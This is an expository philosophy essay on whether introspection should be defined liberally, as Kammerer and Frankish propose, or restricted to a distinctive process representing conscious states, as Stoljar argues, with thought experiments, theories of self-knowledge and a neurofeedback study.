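# Should introspection be defined as a distinct way of representing one's own conscious states?

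## Two definitions of introspection and where they differ

Introspection is how a mind learns about its own current states, such as being in pain, wanting coffee or doubting what it has just heard. Philosophers use what people learn in this way as evidence about consciousness, emotion and belief. The first experimental psychologists, in the late nineteenth century, used introspection as their core method of observation. Sackur (2026) recounts in *Introspection* that the method collapsed in the 1920s because rival observers had only their own reports to set against each other, and that psychologists returned to introspection in the early 2000s as one mental ability among others to study. There is still no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) starts by describing it as a means of learning about one's ongoing or very recent mental life, but adds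 that no simple characterisation is widely accepted.

A woman in the middle of an argument may come to believe that she is angry in several ways. She may feel the anger. She may miss the feeling but infer that she is angry from her raised voice and the others backing away, much as she would infer it about anybody else. Or a friend may tell her so, and she may believe him. (Being told can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Kate accepts her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother, when in fact she trusts her.) In each case the woman ends up with the same belief, "I am angry", and can act on it in the same way, for instance by leaving the room. Most philosophers would say that she introspects only if she feels the anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that few people would call it introspection to learn of one's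 anger from one's face in a mirror. The dispute is over whether a definition of introspection ought to match that judgement.

### The two definitions

Two philosophers, Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, proposed a deliberately wide definition, so that researchers could ask how animals, machines and other unfamiliar minds might represent themselves. In the same journal issue Stoljar (2023), in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, replied that the definition was too wide to mark out a subject of research. He kept its structure and added two words. Lightly reworded, the definitions run:

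Under the liberal definition, introspection is a process through which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its current behaviour.

> On the restricted definition, introspection is a *distinctive* process through which a cognitive system represents its own current *conscious* mental states in such a way that it can use the information to control its current behaviour.

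The two definitions share much of their wording, and some of it is broader than it looks. "Current" states include passing ones, such as a twinge of fear, but also long-term memories and standing beliefs that are not active at the moment. The system also does not have to recognise the states as mental. On Kammerer and Frankish's *de re* reading, the process must represent something that is in fact a mental state, but it can do so under any description or none. They imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly, but whose brains monitor their behaviour and turn the results into colours. A raised voice, rapid gestures and the frightened looks of others would make such a person see the colour red. The red would represent anger even if the person had no concept of anger.

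The clause about behaviour requires only that the information be available for controlling behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish have in mind the sort of control a person has when she notices a strong temptation to start an argument and can avoid the situation. She need not avoid it, and they allow that some of what a meditator learns may never guide any action. They use the clause to exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain images or behavioural data, because with present technology her method would not usually give her information she could use to control her behaviour immediately. Stoljar disputes that the clause excludes her.

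His own additions do exclude her. By "distinctive" Stoljar means distinct from the kinds of perception and inference people use to represent the conscious states of others (looking, listening and reasoning from behaviour). He grants that people can learn about themselves in those ways too, but he claims they also have another way, and he reserves the word "introspection" for it. The requirement that introspection be distinctive in this sense is the distinctness condition, and the requirement that the states be conscious is the consciousness condition.

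The distinctness condition has better support in existing usage than the consciousness condition. Stoljar describes the contrast between knowing oneself and knowing others as a major theme of the philosophical literature, but he cites Wikipedia for the limit to conscious states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also supports distinctness. Its minimal requirements for introspection include a "first-person condition", which excludes any process that yields knowledge of one's own mind and of other minds in a similar manner. They do not include a requirement that the states be conscious. The encyclopedia lists attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, alongside conscious experiences as the most common targets of introspection, and leaves open how far the two groups overlap.

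Kammerer and Frankish think it undeniable that humans introspect in the liberal sense. Whether anyone introspects in the restricted sense is a substantive question, and Stoljar names Gilbert Ryle, and perhaps Fred Dretske, as philosophers who would answer no. The angry woman introspects on both definitions if she feels her anger, but only on the liberal definition if she infers it from her voice. The same seems to hold if she takes her friend's word for it, since she represents her own anger and can act on the information, but learned of it by hearing.

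### Terms used in the dispute

Both sides use "mental state" mainly for the beliefs, desires, intentions, perceptions, sensations, emotions and moods of everyday psychology. Kammerer and Frankish also include any states that play comparable roles in robots or aliens. A first-order state is a mental state about the world, such as anger at a colleague or the belief that the shop is shut. Realising that one is angry is not first-order, because it concerns another of one's own states. Kammerer and Frankish illustrate the distinction with a "minimal mind", a system that senses, acts, lives among similar minds and has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but does not represent these states for its own use. Designing a form of introspection means deciding what to add to a minimal mind.

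"Conscious" has two relevant meanings. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to be furious. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Anger during a quarrel is normally conscious in both senses, while the brain processing that separates the sounds of speech is usually thought to be conscious in neither. The distinction matters because Kammerer and Frankish are illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. If "conscious" in the restricted definition meant phenomenally conscious, then on their view there would be no states to introspect. Stoljar does not insist on that meaning. He says only that most people, including illusionists, accept some sense in which certain psychological states are conscious and others are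 not, and access consciousness is an obvious candidate.

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. A student monitors when she judges that she has not yet learned a list, and exercises control when she goes back to the list because of that judgement. Sackur treats introspection as the part of monitoring whose results a creature can express. The expression need not be verbal, since experimenters have given macaque monkeys a way to signal whether they have the impression of seeing something. This usage, from cognitive science, matches neither of the philosophers' definitions. It requires the creature to be able to express what it has monitored, which the liberal definition does not, and it does not require a process different from the one used to understand others.

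The terms "mindreading" and "theory of mind" are also easy to confuse. Mindreading is representing the mental states of others, by whatever process. A theory of mind is a body of information about how agents think, feel and act, comparable to the intuitive physics people use to predict where a ball will land. A creature may use a theory of mind to read others' minds, and it may also apply the same theory to itself. The woman who reasons from her raised voice to her anger does the latter, and on the liberal definition she is introspecting. If she used the same theory to work out that her brother was angry, she would be mindreading.

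### Why the two conditions are independent

Stoljar adopts both conditions, but neither implies the other. A person may learn of their own conscious state by ordinary inference from their behaviour, and might in principle learn of an unconscious one through a process that no one uses on other people. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Distinct process | Process shared with mindreading |
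|---|---|---|
| **Conscious target** | Lying silent and still, a person notices that her toe hurts. | A person feels herself smiling and concludes that she is happy. |
| **Unconscious target** | A machine's internal log shows that it formed one of its inactive beliefs before noon. | A man who has never been conscious of liking Thai food infers that he does from his long drives to get it. |

The liberal definition includes all four cases, provided that the information can guide what the person or machine does next. The restricted definition includes only the painful toe. There are also two possible definitions in between: one keeps only the distinctness condition and includes the toe and the log, and the other keeps only the consciousness condition and includes the toe and the smile. An argument for one of Stoljar's restrictions therefore doesn't by itself support the other.

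The machine with the log, the least familiar of the four cases, comes from Kammerer and Frankish, who point out that people cannot tell by introspection when they acquired their beliefs, although a personal computer easily records when its files changed. A human example is harder to find, but one candidate is the "Monitoring Mechanism" proposed by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich. It copies a person's stored desire, say that her father fly to Hong Kong on Sunday, and produces the belief that she has this desire. If the desire was dormant at the time, there was nothing it was like to have it, so it was not phenomenally conscious. But she could have reported it if asked, which arguably makes it access-conscious. Whether the case belongs in the lower row therefore depends on which sense of "conscious" one adopts.

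### How the main theories of introspection fare

Philosophers have mostly taken one of four approaches to explaining how people know their own minds. The approaches differ on what the process is and which mental states it applies to.

According to inner sense theories, introspection is like perception. In David Armstrong's version, the brain scans its own states and produces representations of them. This version meets the distinctness condition because the scanner is directed at the subject's own mind, though Armstrong allowed that it might in principle link to someone else's. It need not meet the consciousness condition, since the scanner could detect inactive beliefs as well as pains.

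Transparency theories hold that people learn what they think by attending to the world. In Gareth Evans's example, if you are asked whether you believe that there will be a third world war, you consider the prospects for war. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule, *if p, believe that you believe that p*. The rule is useless for finding out what other people believe, so the process is distinct in that respect. But it may start from ordinary outward perception, and Byrne treats it as an inference, so it meets the distinctness condition only if that condition concerns the particular kind of inference. The rule is also not limited to conscious beliefs.

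According to acquaintance theories, which philosophers usually trace to Bertrand Russell, a person is aware of a current experience with nothing between the awareness and the experience. These theories meet both conditions most easily, since they mainly concern conscious experience and no one is acquainted with another's pain. They fit less well with the view, shared by both sides, that introspection is a form of representation. Acquaintance theorists typically deny that acquaintance is representation at all, and Kammerer and Frankish count it as representation only as a limiting case, by stretching the word.

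Self-interpretation theories hold that people work out their own attitudes from evidence, including their behaviour, feelings and inner speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers proposes that a single mindreading system evolved for dealing with others and only later came to serve self-knowledge. Self-knowledge of beliefs and desires, conscious or not, then fails the distinctness condition because it relies on the same system as knowledge of other people's minds. Carruthers makes an exception for states that a person can recognise from sensory data alone.

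If Carruthers is right, his account explains how people introspect their beliefs under the liberal definition, but implies that they don't introspect them under the restricted one. His psychological claim is the same under both definitions, and the evidence for it remains contested. Some philosophers also think people use several of these methods, depending on the state in question. On that view, a restricted definition would have to separate introspective ways of knowing oneself from other ways, while a liberal definition would count them all as introspective.

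### The 2023 symposium

The exchange took place in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which printed Kammerer and Frankish's paper with fifteen commentaries, including Stoljar's, and a reply in which they revised and extended their proposal. Kammerer and Frankish (2025) later reissued the collection as a book, *The Landscape of Introspection*. Several commentators applied the programme to particular minds. Browning and Veit (2023) looked beyond humans in *Studying introspection in animals and AIs*, and Robert Long wrote about large language models. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) proposed measures meant to separate introspective ability from biases in how a subject responds. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023) raised a difficulty for the words "its own", which Stoljar left untouched.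 It describes a mind, modelled on one in a science fiction novel, that is spread out in space and is not clearly one subject or many. When one part of it represents the state of another, there may be no fact about whether a single mind is introspecting or two minds are communicating.

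## The case for a liberal definition

Kammerer and Frankish wanted a working definition of introspection for an engineering question: given a mind that perceives, wants and acts but cannot represent its own states, in what ways could someone equip it to do so? They were not trying to analyse the everyday concept or the one philosophers use. The quality of their definition therefore depends largely on whether that question is worth asking and whether some of the answers it allows are in fact impossible.

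### The three conditions

The definition sets one condition each on the target, nature and function of introspection. The target must be the system's own current mental states. Kammerer and Frankish read this *de re*, so the system need not recognise the states as mental. It might register only that it is in a state of one type rather than another.

A *de dicto* reading, by contrast, would require a system to represent its states as mental. That would exclude every creature without the concept of a mental state before anyone had looked at how it works. The *de re* reading also allows a device to get the character of its states badly wrong and still introspect them. Kammerer and Frankish think some such mistakes might even benefit the creature.

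The second condition is that introspection represents its target. Kammerer and Frankish take no side on what makes one thing represent another. They also allow the representation to arise in any way, whether through inference, something like perception, or a process nobody has yet described. The distinctness condition would have to go here, and they deliberately leave it out.

The third condition is function. A system can share or withhold information about its own states to influence others, use it to regulate how those states affect what it does, or store it. Someone who has repeatedly noticed her fondness for unhealthy food may decide to avoid the places that serve it.

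Kammerer and Frankish also assume, though their definition does not say so, that introspective information is globally accessible, meaning that it reaches the whole system and not just part of it. Introspection usually produces a belief about one's own state, or a feeling (of being unsure, for example) that can lead directly to such a belief. If a mechanism deep in the visual system corrected another mechanism and nothing reached the rest of the mind, that would not be introspection.

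This assumption helps with one objection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that self-monitoring is everywhere, including in sweating, the immune system and a network of household thermostats, and that a definition built on it makes introspection trivial. But a person has no access to the monitoring involved in sweating and immune responses. The thermostats have no mental states to monitor, and Zakharova expects Kammerer and Frankish to say so. She therefore imagines that the thermostats' states are closely correlated with a person's mental states. On the *de re* reading, she says, the person could then "introspect" by checking the display.

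A state does not represent anger merely because it correlates with anger. Someone who reads on a display that the hall is at 22 degrees represents the hall's temperature, even if the hall happens to reach 22 degrees whenever she is angry. But if she knew about the correlation and used the display to find out whether she was angry, she would be representing her anger and could act on it at once. The liberal definition would then count her as introspecting, just as it counts the woman who infers her anger from her raised voice. Kammerer and Frankish already admit that their definition covers processes many people would not call introspective, so the example illustrates that drawback without adding a new one.

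### Why define it so widely?

Their main reason is that a richer definition might carry human peculiarities into the study of other minds. People are unlikely to mistake the human senses for the only possible ones, because they know that snakes detect infrared, bats find their way by echoes, and pigeons and sharks sense magnetic fields. There are no such familiar examples for introspection, so it is easy to assume that any mind that knows itself must do so the way humans seem to. A definition that mentioned privacy, authority or a first-person perspective would make that assumption part of what introspection means. Browning and Veit share the worry, pointing out that research confined to humans could produce at best a theory of human introspection.

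A wider definition might also help people understand themselves. If quite different mechanisms could have done the same job, people can ask why humans evolved the ones they have, but asking this requires some idea of the alternatives.

Kammerer and Frankish compare their project to a proposal in astrobiology. In 2020 Bartlett and Wong introduced the word "lyfe" for a category that includes both life on Earth and kinds of life not yet discovered. They thought that people searching other planets need some idea beforehand of what would count as a find. The comparison supports studying a wide class of self-representing systems. It gives less support to calling the whole class "introspection", because Bartlett and Wong coined a new word instead of broadening the meaning of "life".

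A liberal definition can also accommodate competing theories of introspection. Armstrong's inner scanner and Carruthers's mindreading system cannot both fully explain how people know their beliefs, but each may describe how some mind could know its own. Kammerer and Frankish propose to include both in a single account of the possible forms of introspection.

### A map of possible devices

Kammerer and Frankish's map starts from the minimal mind. Adding introspection means installing a device that represents this mind's first-order states. The designer has to choose what information the device receives, how it processes that information and what it produces. Kammerer and Frankish describe three dimensions along which such devices can vary by degree.

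| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Directness of the input | The first-order state itself causes or makes up the representation, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. | Many steps intervene, as between the weather outside and the pixels of a weather app. |
| Format of the output | The output resembles a sensation. | The output resembles a belief, with parts that can recombine and links to other beliefs. |
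| Flexibility of the working | The wider system cannot adjust it, just as knowing about a visual illusion does not make it go away. | The wider system can adjust it, as people learn the social norms of another culture and switch to them. |

Armstrong's scanner and Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism both lie at the direct end of the first dimension, but the Monitoring Mechanism's output resembles a belief. A person who deliberately interprets herself with a theory she can revise has a flexible device, while Carruthers's mindreading system is comparatively fixed. Kammerer and Frankish mark acquaintance with a question mark. On this picture, someone who defends the scanner against the mindreading system is making a claim about where humans lie on the map, and can still agree with the other side about what introspection is.

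Commentators disagreed about how much the map can do. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, calls the framework an attractive tool for evaluating and developing accounts of introspection. Spener (2023), in *A Framework for Self-Representational Capacities?*, doubts that such an ambitious map is feasible, citing a distinction between real systems, models of them and the frameworks in which people build models. The axes also give some reason for caution. Kammerer and Frankish acknowledge that the format dimension combines three things (whether the output uses concepts, whether its parts recombine and how far it connects with other beliefs), and a theory might score high on one and low on another, which would make exact comparison between theories difficult. This matters less for their other aim, finding regions of the map where no theory of human introspection lies.

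The creature that sees red when it is angry comes from one of those regions. Suppose the woman in the argument is such a creature, and she sees red and leaves the room. The input is as indirect as it would be if she had reasoned about her behaviour, but the output is a sensation. Signs of sadness would make her see blue, and signs of bitterness yellow. The device is inflexible if the colours never change, though Kammerer and Frankish also imagine a version in which training produces new shades for finer distinctions between emotions.

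Theories of human introspection tend to pair directness with something like perception, and indirectness with thought. The creature doesn't fit these pairings. It also bears on the distinctness condition, because the woman would not notice herself inferring anything. She might seem to know her anger as immediately as she knows a pain, even though the device relied on evidence available to everyone in the room. If so, a person's impression that she "just knows" what she feels is weak evidence that she knows it by a process unlike those she uses to learn what others feel.

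Another empty region would contain a flexible inner sense that monitors mental states directly and produces sensation-like outputs that change with training and attention. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that some forms of meditation come close to this, though they are unsure whether meditation is flexible enough.

Two devices could share a position on all three dimensions and still pick out different things, because their *repertoires* could differ. A device's repertoire is the set of groupings it can make among mental states and the ways it can characterise the groups. A device might put moods and emotions together or keep them apart, and it might characterise moods as moods or as a kind of perception. Human introspection seems to separate states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, from states that represent what to bring about, such as intentions. It does not seem to register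 how much energy a state uses, although a mind could in principle notice that mental arithmetic uses more than daydreaming.

Finally, a mind may have one device or many, and the devices may pool their results or compete for influence. Kammerer and Frankish summarise a possible form of introspection as *u*{*D*₁*R*₁, *D*₂*R*₂, …}, where each *D* is a device, each *R* is its repertoire and *u* measures how unified the whole is. Nobody has said how to measure *u*, so the formula only classifies forms of introspection. They count a region of the map of possible forms as interesting, to a first approximation, if it includes forms that efficiently supply information for controlling behaviour, though a form that does this for one kind of mind may be useless to another.

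### The phenomenalist, the neuralist and the controller

Three imaginary creatures illustrate how far repertoires might differ from the human one.

The phenomenalist has a single introspective device, whose concepts are all concepts of how things feel. The device represents many kinds of internal state but characterises each as a basic feeling, as different from the next as an experience of red is from one of green. Where a person would find that she is angry and wants coffee, the phenomenalist finds that it is in state X and state Y. It may learn from experience that X usually comes before shouting, but it can't learn this by introspection alone. Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether its states really are phenomenal. The example distinguishes a state's having a phenomenal character from a device's characterising it as having one.

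The idea of the neuralist comes from Paul Churchland, who in 1985 imagined that people might one day introspect in the vocabulary of neuroscience. A neuralist would notice dopamine levels in its limbic system, or the firing rate of a particular pathway. Churchland thought human introspection was flexible enough for people to learn this. Kammerer and Frankish need only the weaker claim that some mind could work this way. If one could, it might know its own states accurately and in detail without using the concepts of belief, desire or emotion.

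The controller characterises its states only as abilities to do things. A person remembers that her card's PIN is 3336, whereas the controller finds that it can pay and withdraw money. When a stranger threatens it, it finds that it can no longer walk straight or talk back but can still run, not that it is afraid. Of the three cases, this one depends most on the *de re* reading, since none of the controller's representations even looks like a description of a mind. But that reading is hard to apply here, because being able to withdraw money depends on having the card as well as on remembering the PIN. If the controller loses its card and notices that it can no longer pay, it has learned about a change outside its mind. Kammerer and Frankish stipulate that the device represents internal states, but a researcher who met such a creature would need some way to tell which of its discoveries were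 about its mind.

Kammerer and Frankish treat it as an open question whether any of these repertoires would serve a creature well.

### Two arguments that the map is too large

Someone might reply that many of these creatures are not merely inefficient but impossible, or at least that they would not be introspecting. Kammerer and Frankish construct two arguments to that effect. The first is the argument from phenomenality:

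1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it has phenomenally conscious states.
3. Introspection presents phenomenally conscious states to their owner as they really are.

It follows that every introspecting system represents its phenomenally conscious states as they really are. That would exclude the neuralist and the controller, which do not use phenomenal concepts, and any creature that misapplies them.

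Kammerer and Frankish cite John Searle for the second premise. He held that mental phenomena are "essentially connected with consciousness". Philosophers call the third premise the revelation thesis. Kammerer and Frankish reply that many philosophers deny the second premise and many naturalists deny the third, but that alone does not settle whether the premises are true.

They also argue that the third premise is more plausible as a claim about a primitive awareness that comes with having an experience and involves no representation, which is not what they mean by introspection. If the premise concerned introspection by means of representations, any creature with phenomenally conscious states would have to represent them, and a creature unable to do so could not feel pain. Few people accept that. A "qualiablind" creature could have the primitive awareness but be unable to make judgements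 about its experiences or use them to guide its behaviour. An argument about primitive awareness therefore places no limit on the representing devices on the map. This reply is better than the first, because it works even for someone who believes the revelation thesis.

Even a sound version of the argument would not establish Stoljar's consciousness condition. Its conclusion is that every introspecting system gets an accurate view of its conscious states, but such a system could also introspect unconscious states.

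The second argument, from transcendental subjectivity, takes its inspiration from Kant's remark that the words "I think" must be able to accompany all of a subject's representations:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. A system has genuine mental states only if it can judge of them, "These are my thoughts".
3. Making that judgement requires the concept of self and the concept of thought.

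Any system that introspects would then have both concepts. This requirement seems to exclude less than Kammerer and Frankish think. They take it to exclude all devices with sensation-like outputs and some with conceptual outputs, but a woman could have both concepts, and apply them to herself in the ordinary way, while learning of her anger through a sensation of red. The argument counts only against minds that lack the concepts altogether. The second premise is also very demanding, since it implies that any infant or animal unable to make the judgement has no genuine mental states. Kammerer and Frankish do not contest it. They reply that someone could accept all the premises and still treat the conclusion as a point about words, and they make the same reply to the argument from phenomenality.

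### Does "introspection*" make the dispute verbal?

Kammerer and Frankish reply to the argument from phenomenality by introducing two terms. "Mental*" applies to states that function like genuine mental states but are not phenomenal, and "introspection*" has the liberal definition with "mental or mental*" in place of "mental". A reader convinced by the argument can read "introspection*" wherever Kammerer and Frankish write "introspection", and they expect the inquiry to lose little. For the Kantian argument they offer "introspection**", which covers states that function like mental ones in creatures without the required concepts.

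A common test for whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see what the two sides still disagree about. If a follower of Searle and a defender of the liberal definition talk only of "self-representation", they can agree that a controller without phenomenal states represents its own internal states and uses the information. They will still disagree about whether those states are mental. That is a real question about minds, but its answer makes no difference to how the controller works. The reply therefore succeeds against the two a priori arguments.

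Adding an asterisk to the word does not answer Stoljar in the same way. He accepts that people may define the word as liberally as they like, but complains that the resulting class is too miscellaneous to study, and an asterisk does not change what belongs to that class. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word, but if the word were banned, people would still disagree about which processes belong together in a single inquiry.

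A second gap is that the asterisk changes only the target of introspection, while the distinctness condition restricts the process. When the woman infers from her raised voice that she is angry, everyone can agree that her anger is a genuine and conscious mental state. Replacing "mental" with "mental*" doesn't settle whether she introspects it. Kammerer and Frankish would need another label for representing one's own states by any process, and they could coin one just as easily.

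The liberal definition's proponents more or less concede the word "introspection" to the traditional approach. They say that their definition is not an analysis of anyone's concept, that people who prefer the traditional approach may have good reasons, and that such people can take the programme to be about a theoretically interesting kind of self-representation. This concession does the programme little harm, but it affects how others may use the results. People treat introspective reports as evidence about consciousness, and Zakharova notes that researchers have already drawn on the liberal approach in proposals for finding signs of consciousness in language models. Discovering that a system introspects* would not by itself be evidence that it is conscious, because the starred definition deliberately includes systems with no phenomenal states.

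### How much depends on illusionism?

Illusionism gives Kammerer and Frankish a motive for defining introspection liberally. They believe people are wrong about one of the things that seem most obvious about their own minds, so they distrust any definition based on how introspection seems from the inside. They also cannot accept the second premise of the argument from phenomenality. If genuine mental states require phenomenal consciousness and there is no phenomenal consciousness, then nobody has ever had a mental state or introspected one.

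But a realist about phenomenal consciousness can accept almost everything else in their case. The map does not presuppose that phenomenal states are unreal, and the phenomenalist is a coherent creature whether or not they are real. A realist can doubt the revelation thesis because people often seem to misdescribe their experiences. The starred definitions don't depend on illusionism either, since Kammerer and Frankish offer them to people who think genuine mentality requires consciousness. A realist who studies octopuses has just as much reason to worry about human-centred assumptions.

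Illusionism is a stronger objection to one particular restriction, limiting introspection to phenomenal states, because for an illusionist this would leave nothing to introspect. How troubling this is depends on what "phenomenal" means. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Kammerer's 2025 paper *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* addresses this problem. A loaded definition makes consciousness hard to fit into a physical world, which makes illusionism attractive but risks misrepresenting its opponents, while an innocent definition seems to make illusionism unattractive.

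An illusionist could also limit introspection to "quasi-phenomenal" states, the ones that people mistake for phenomenal states. Kammerer and a co-author similarly argue in *A science of chimeras?* that research on non-human consciousness could continue under illusionism if it studied something quasi-phenomenal instead. Or the illusionist could adopt Stoljar's suggestion and use some other sense of "conscious". Illusionism also provides no objection to the distinctness condition. Even if phenomenal consciousness does not exist, we can still ask whether the woman learns of her anger by a process she could not use on her brother.

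## The case for restricting the definition

Stoljar admires the open-mindedness of Kammerer and Frankish's project and thinks some similar projects are worth pursuing. But he complains that the liberal definition covers too miscellaneous a class to study, and he supports this complaint with a comparison and a set of parodies.

### A science of Tuesdays

Stoljar thinks a research programme needs a natural class, meaning one where membership brings other features with it. To illustrate the point, he borrows the phrase "A Science of Tuesdays" from the title of a 2000 book review by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology. Many things happen on Tuesdays, but someone who had studied a hundred of them would know nothing about the next, because happening on a Tuesday does not bring other features with it. Being gold does bring other features with it, so a chemist who has measured the melting point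 of a few pure samples knows the melting point of the rest.

Stoljar changes only the target of the liberal definition to show that it does not pick out a natural class. He defines "bistrospection" as a process through which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that lets it use the information to control its current behaviour. "Maestrospection" does the same for famous conductors, and "quatrospection" for the 1970s pop star Suzi Quatro. Suppose two philosophers invite their colleagues to study the possible forms of bistrospection in human, animal, artificial and alien minds, and warn them not to be human-centric. They read the definition *de re*, so it covers any system that represents something that is in fact a restaurant. Bistrospection then includes both aliens landing in front of Flavours of India and mistaking it for a rival group's fuel store, and Stoljar looking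 up nearby restaurants on his phone. All the two cases seem to share is that something represents something. Stoljar concedes that representational processes in general may form a natural class, but the philosophers proposed to study only bistrospection.

The argument, then, is this:

1. A research programme into the possible forms of something needs a natural class, so that findings about some members bear on others.
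2. The processes that fit the liberal definition do not form a natural class.
3. So the liberal definition does not identify a research programme.

Anyone who accepts this argument can still study Armstrong's scanner or Carruthers's mindreading system, but must deny that understanding both would teach us anything about a third way of representing one's own mind.

### The scientist who studies herself

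Kammerer and Frankish do try to exclude some cases, such as a scientist who works out her own mental states from behavioural data or brain images. Their reason is that current technology would not usually let her use the information at once. Stoljar agrees that she is not introspecting, but he is "baffled" by this reason. They ask people to look beyond the limits of present human minds, so the present state of technology ought to be irrelevant. Their reason also fails to exclude cases where she could use the information at once.

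His unusual case is modelled on Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine in the 1950s and tested it on himself. Salk presumably formed beliefs about his own physical condition from the evidence and acted on them. The liberal definition would not exclude a similar scientist who forms beliefs about her own mental states, perhaps unconscious ones, and acts on those beliefs.

When Kammerer and Frankish wrote, neurofeedback could already give people usable information about their own mental states as they occurred. In neurofeedback, a machine records a person's brain activity and gives her information about it in real time. In *Closed-loop training of attention with real-time brain imaging* (2015), deBettencourt, Cohen, Lee and colleagues used it to help people concentrate. Participants lay in an MRI scanner and looked at pictures in which a face and a scene overlapped, attending to one and ignoring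 the other. A computer estimated how well each participant was attending from the pattern of activity across the brain. When it detected a lapse, it made the task harder by strengthening the part of the picture that the participant was supposed to ignore. After one session, these participants concentrated better than a control group whose pictures changed in response to other people's brain activity, and so gave them no information about their own attention.

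On the liberal definition, whether these participants introspected depends on how they interpreted the pictures. Someone who just found the task harder and tried harder may have represented only faces and scenes. But a participant who understood the set-up could take the fading of a face to mean that her mind had wandered, and bring it back. She would be representing her own current mental state on the basis of brain imagery and acting on the information within seconds. This is all the liberal definition requires, so the appeal to current technology does not exclude her.

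Kammerer and Frankish would do better to drop the exclusion. Their definition already includes the woman who infers her anger from her raised voice, and it is hard to see why it should exclude an inference from brain activity. They also look forward to prostheses that people could couple with their minds to enrich their introspection. A scanner that alerts someone when her attention drifts is a crude version of such a prosthesis. Since they call introspection a mental faculty, they could instead require the process to take place inside the mind it represents, but that would be a new condition and would rule out at least some prostheses.

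Kammerer and Frankish accept inferring one's mental states from one's past behaviour as a form of introspection. They exclude the scientist only because her information would usually come too late, or in too unwieldy a form, to guide what she is doing. Zakharova also misreads the passage, taking it to rule out such inference, and then objects that Kammerer and Frankish never explain which kinds of self-monitoring are introspective.

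Stoljar is therefore right that the definition covers the scientist, which its proponents had hoped to avoid. But this is a weaker objection than he suggests. The definition is not meant to capture ordinary usage, so it need not be rejected for conflicting with it. Nor does one unusual case show that the definition groups unrelated things together.

### What Stoljar's definition offers instead

Stoljar's definition excludes the scientist whatever technology she has, because she relies on the sort of evidence she would use on anyone else. It excludes the neurofeedback participant for the same reason, since a technician could watch the same pictures and draw the same conclusion. The distinctness condition is enough to exclude both. The scientist's case therefore doesn't support the consciousness condition, because even if she learned from a scan that she was in pain, which is a conscious state,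 her method would still disqualify her.

Stoljar's definition also makes it a substantive question whether any given creature introspects, and he sees no objection in that. Under his definition, an engineer who wants to give an AI system introspection must build in a distinctive process through which the system represents its own conscious states. Stoljar calls this answer "clear though challenging", but it is less clear than it looks, because the engineer would first have to know which of the system's states are conscious. The liberal definition also leaves substantive questions open. It makes it obvious that humans introspect, but we would still have to find out how they do it and whether pigeons or robots do it at all.

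Stoljar thinks a version of the original project survives his restrictions, since different minds may have different distinctive processes, and some may have several. His example is a Russellian mind, one that is directly acquainted with its conscious states in roughly Bertrand Russell's sense. He doubts that human minds are like this, but he can imagine one that is, so there are at least two possible forms of introspection. Much of Kammerer and Frankish's map would also survive. A neuralist that detected its conscious states directly would still introspect, even though it described them as firing rates. The restrictions would mostly exclude indirect cases, in which a mind applies to itself the methods it uses on others.

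The advantage Stoljar discusses at most length is that his definition separates the study of introspection from the study of theory of mind. He compares the relation between the two with the relation between theory of mind and perception. Researchers can study how a creature sees separately from what it believes about minds in general, and then ask how the two interact, for instance whether its theory of mind describes its own eyesight correctly or influences the beliefs it forms by looking. On the restricted definition, they can study introspection and theory of mind in the same way. The situation is messier for Kammerer and Frankish, who admit that nobody agrees on how theory of mind and introspection are related, and that anyone who studies how human introspection varies may have to reinterpret data that others collected for different purposes.

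This tidiness comes partly from the choice of words. If Carruthers is right that a single mindreading system interprets both other people's minds and our own, researchers would still want to know how well it works on our own minds, what extra evidence it has there (inner speech, for example) and whether it makes different mistakes. Under Stoljar's definition, these would no longer count as questions about introspection, but they would still need answers.

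He finds it curious that, on the liberal definition, a creature introspects when it applies a theory to itself but not when it applies the same theory to others. Similarly, in an autoimmune disease the body attacks its own tissue with much the same antibodies and cells that it uses against infections. Doctors treat autoimmunity as a separate subject because the change of target has serious effects on the body. A difference in target alone can be enough to define a subject worth studying, if it affects what happens next.

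### Do the parodies carry over to one's own states?

A creature's own mental states drive its behaviour. When the woman in the argument realises that she is angry, she learns about one of the causes of what she is about to do, and she can intervene. The state, the representation of it and the behaviour all belong to one system, which gives introspecting systems a common problem, whatever they are made of. Bistrospecting systems, which represent restaurants, have no such common problem, because restaurants have no special connection with the minds that represent them. What a hungry philosopher needs to know about Flavours of India has little to do with what an alien soldier needs to know, and the restaurant does not drive either one's behaviour.

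A better parody would keep the word "own" and concern the processes through which a creature represents the position of its own limbs in a way that lets it control its movements. These include proprioception (the sense of limb position that comes from receptors in muscles and joints), looking at one's feet, and hearing a yoga teacher say that one's left knee is bent. Physiologists who study proprioception leave out the other two, because the receptors work in a distinct way and can fail independently. This supports Stoljar, since scientists in a neighbouring field found it useful to restrict their subject to one distinct process. But researchers who study movement also ask how the brain combines vision with proprioception to estimate where a hand is. They need the wider class for that, and each group can accept that the other has a subject.

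The example suggests that Stoljar's demand for a natural class is reasonable but he applies it too quickly. Whether a class is natural enough depends on whether findings about it generalise, which is hard to tell from the definition alone.

### Kinds that share a function

In *More Possibilities for Introspection*, Kammerer and Frankish reply to all fifteen commentaries on their original article. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper first addresses critics of the programme, then commentators who tested the map against views and models of human introspection. The original article already contains material for a defence, because it compares introspection with perception, which takes many forms.

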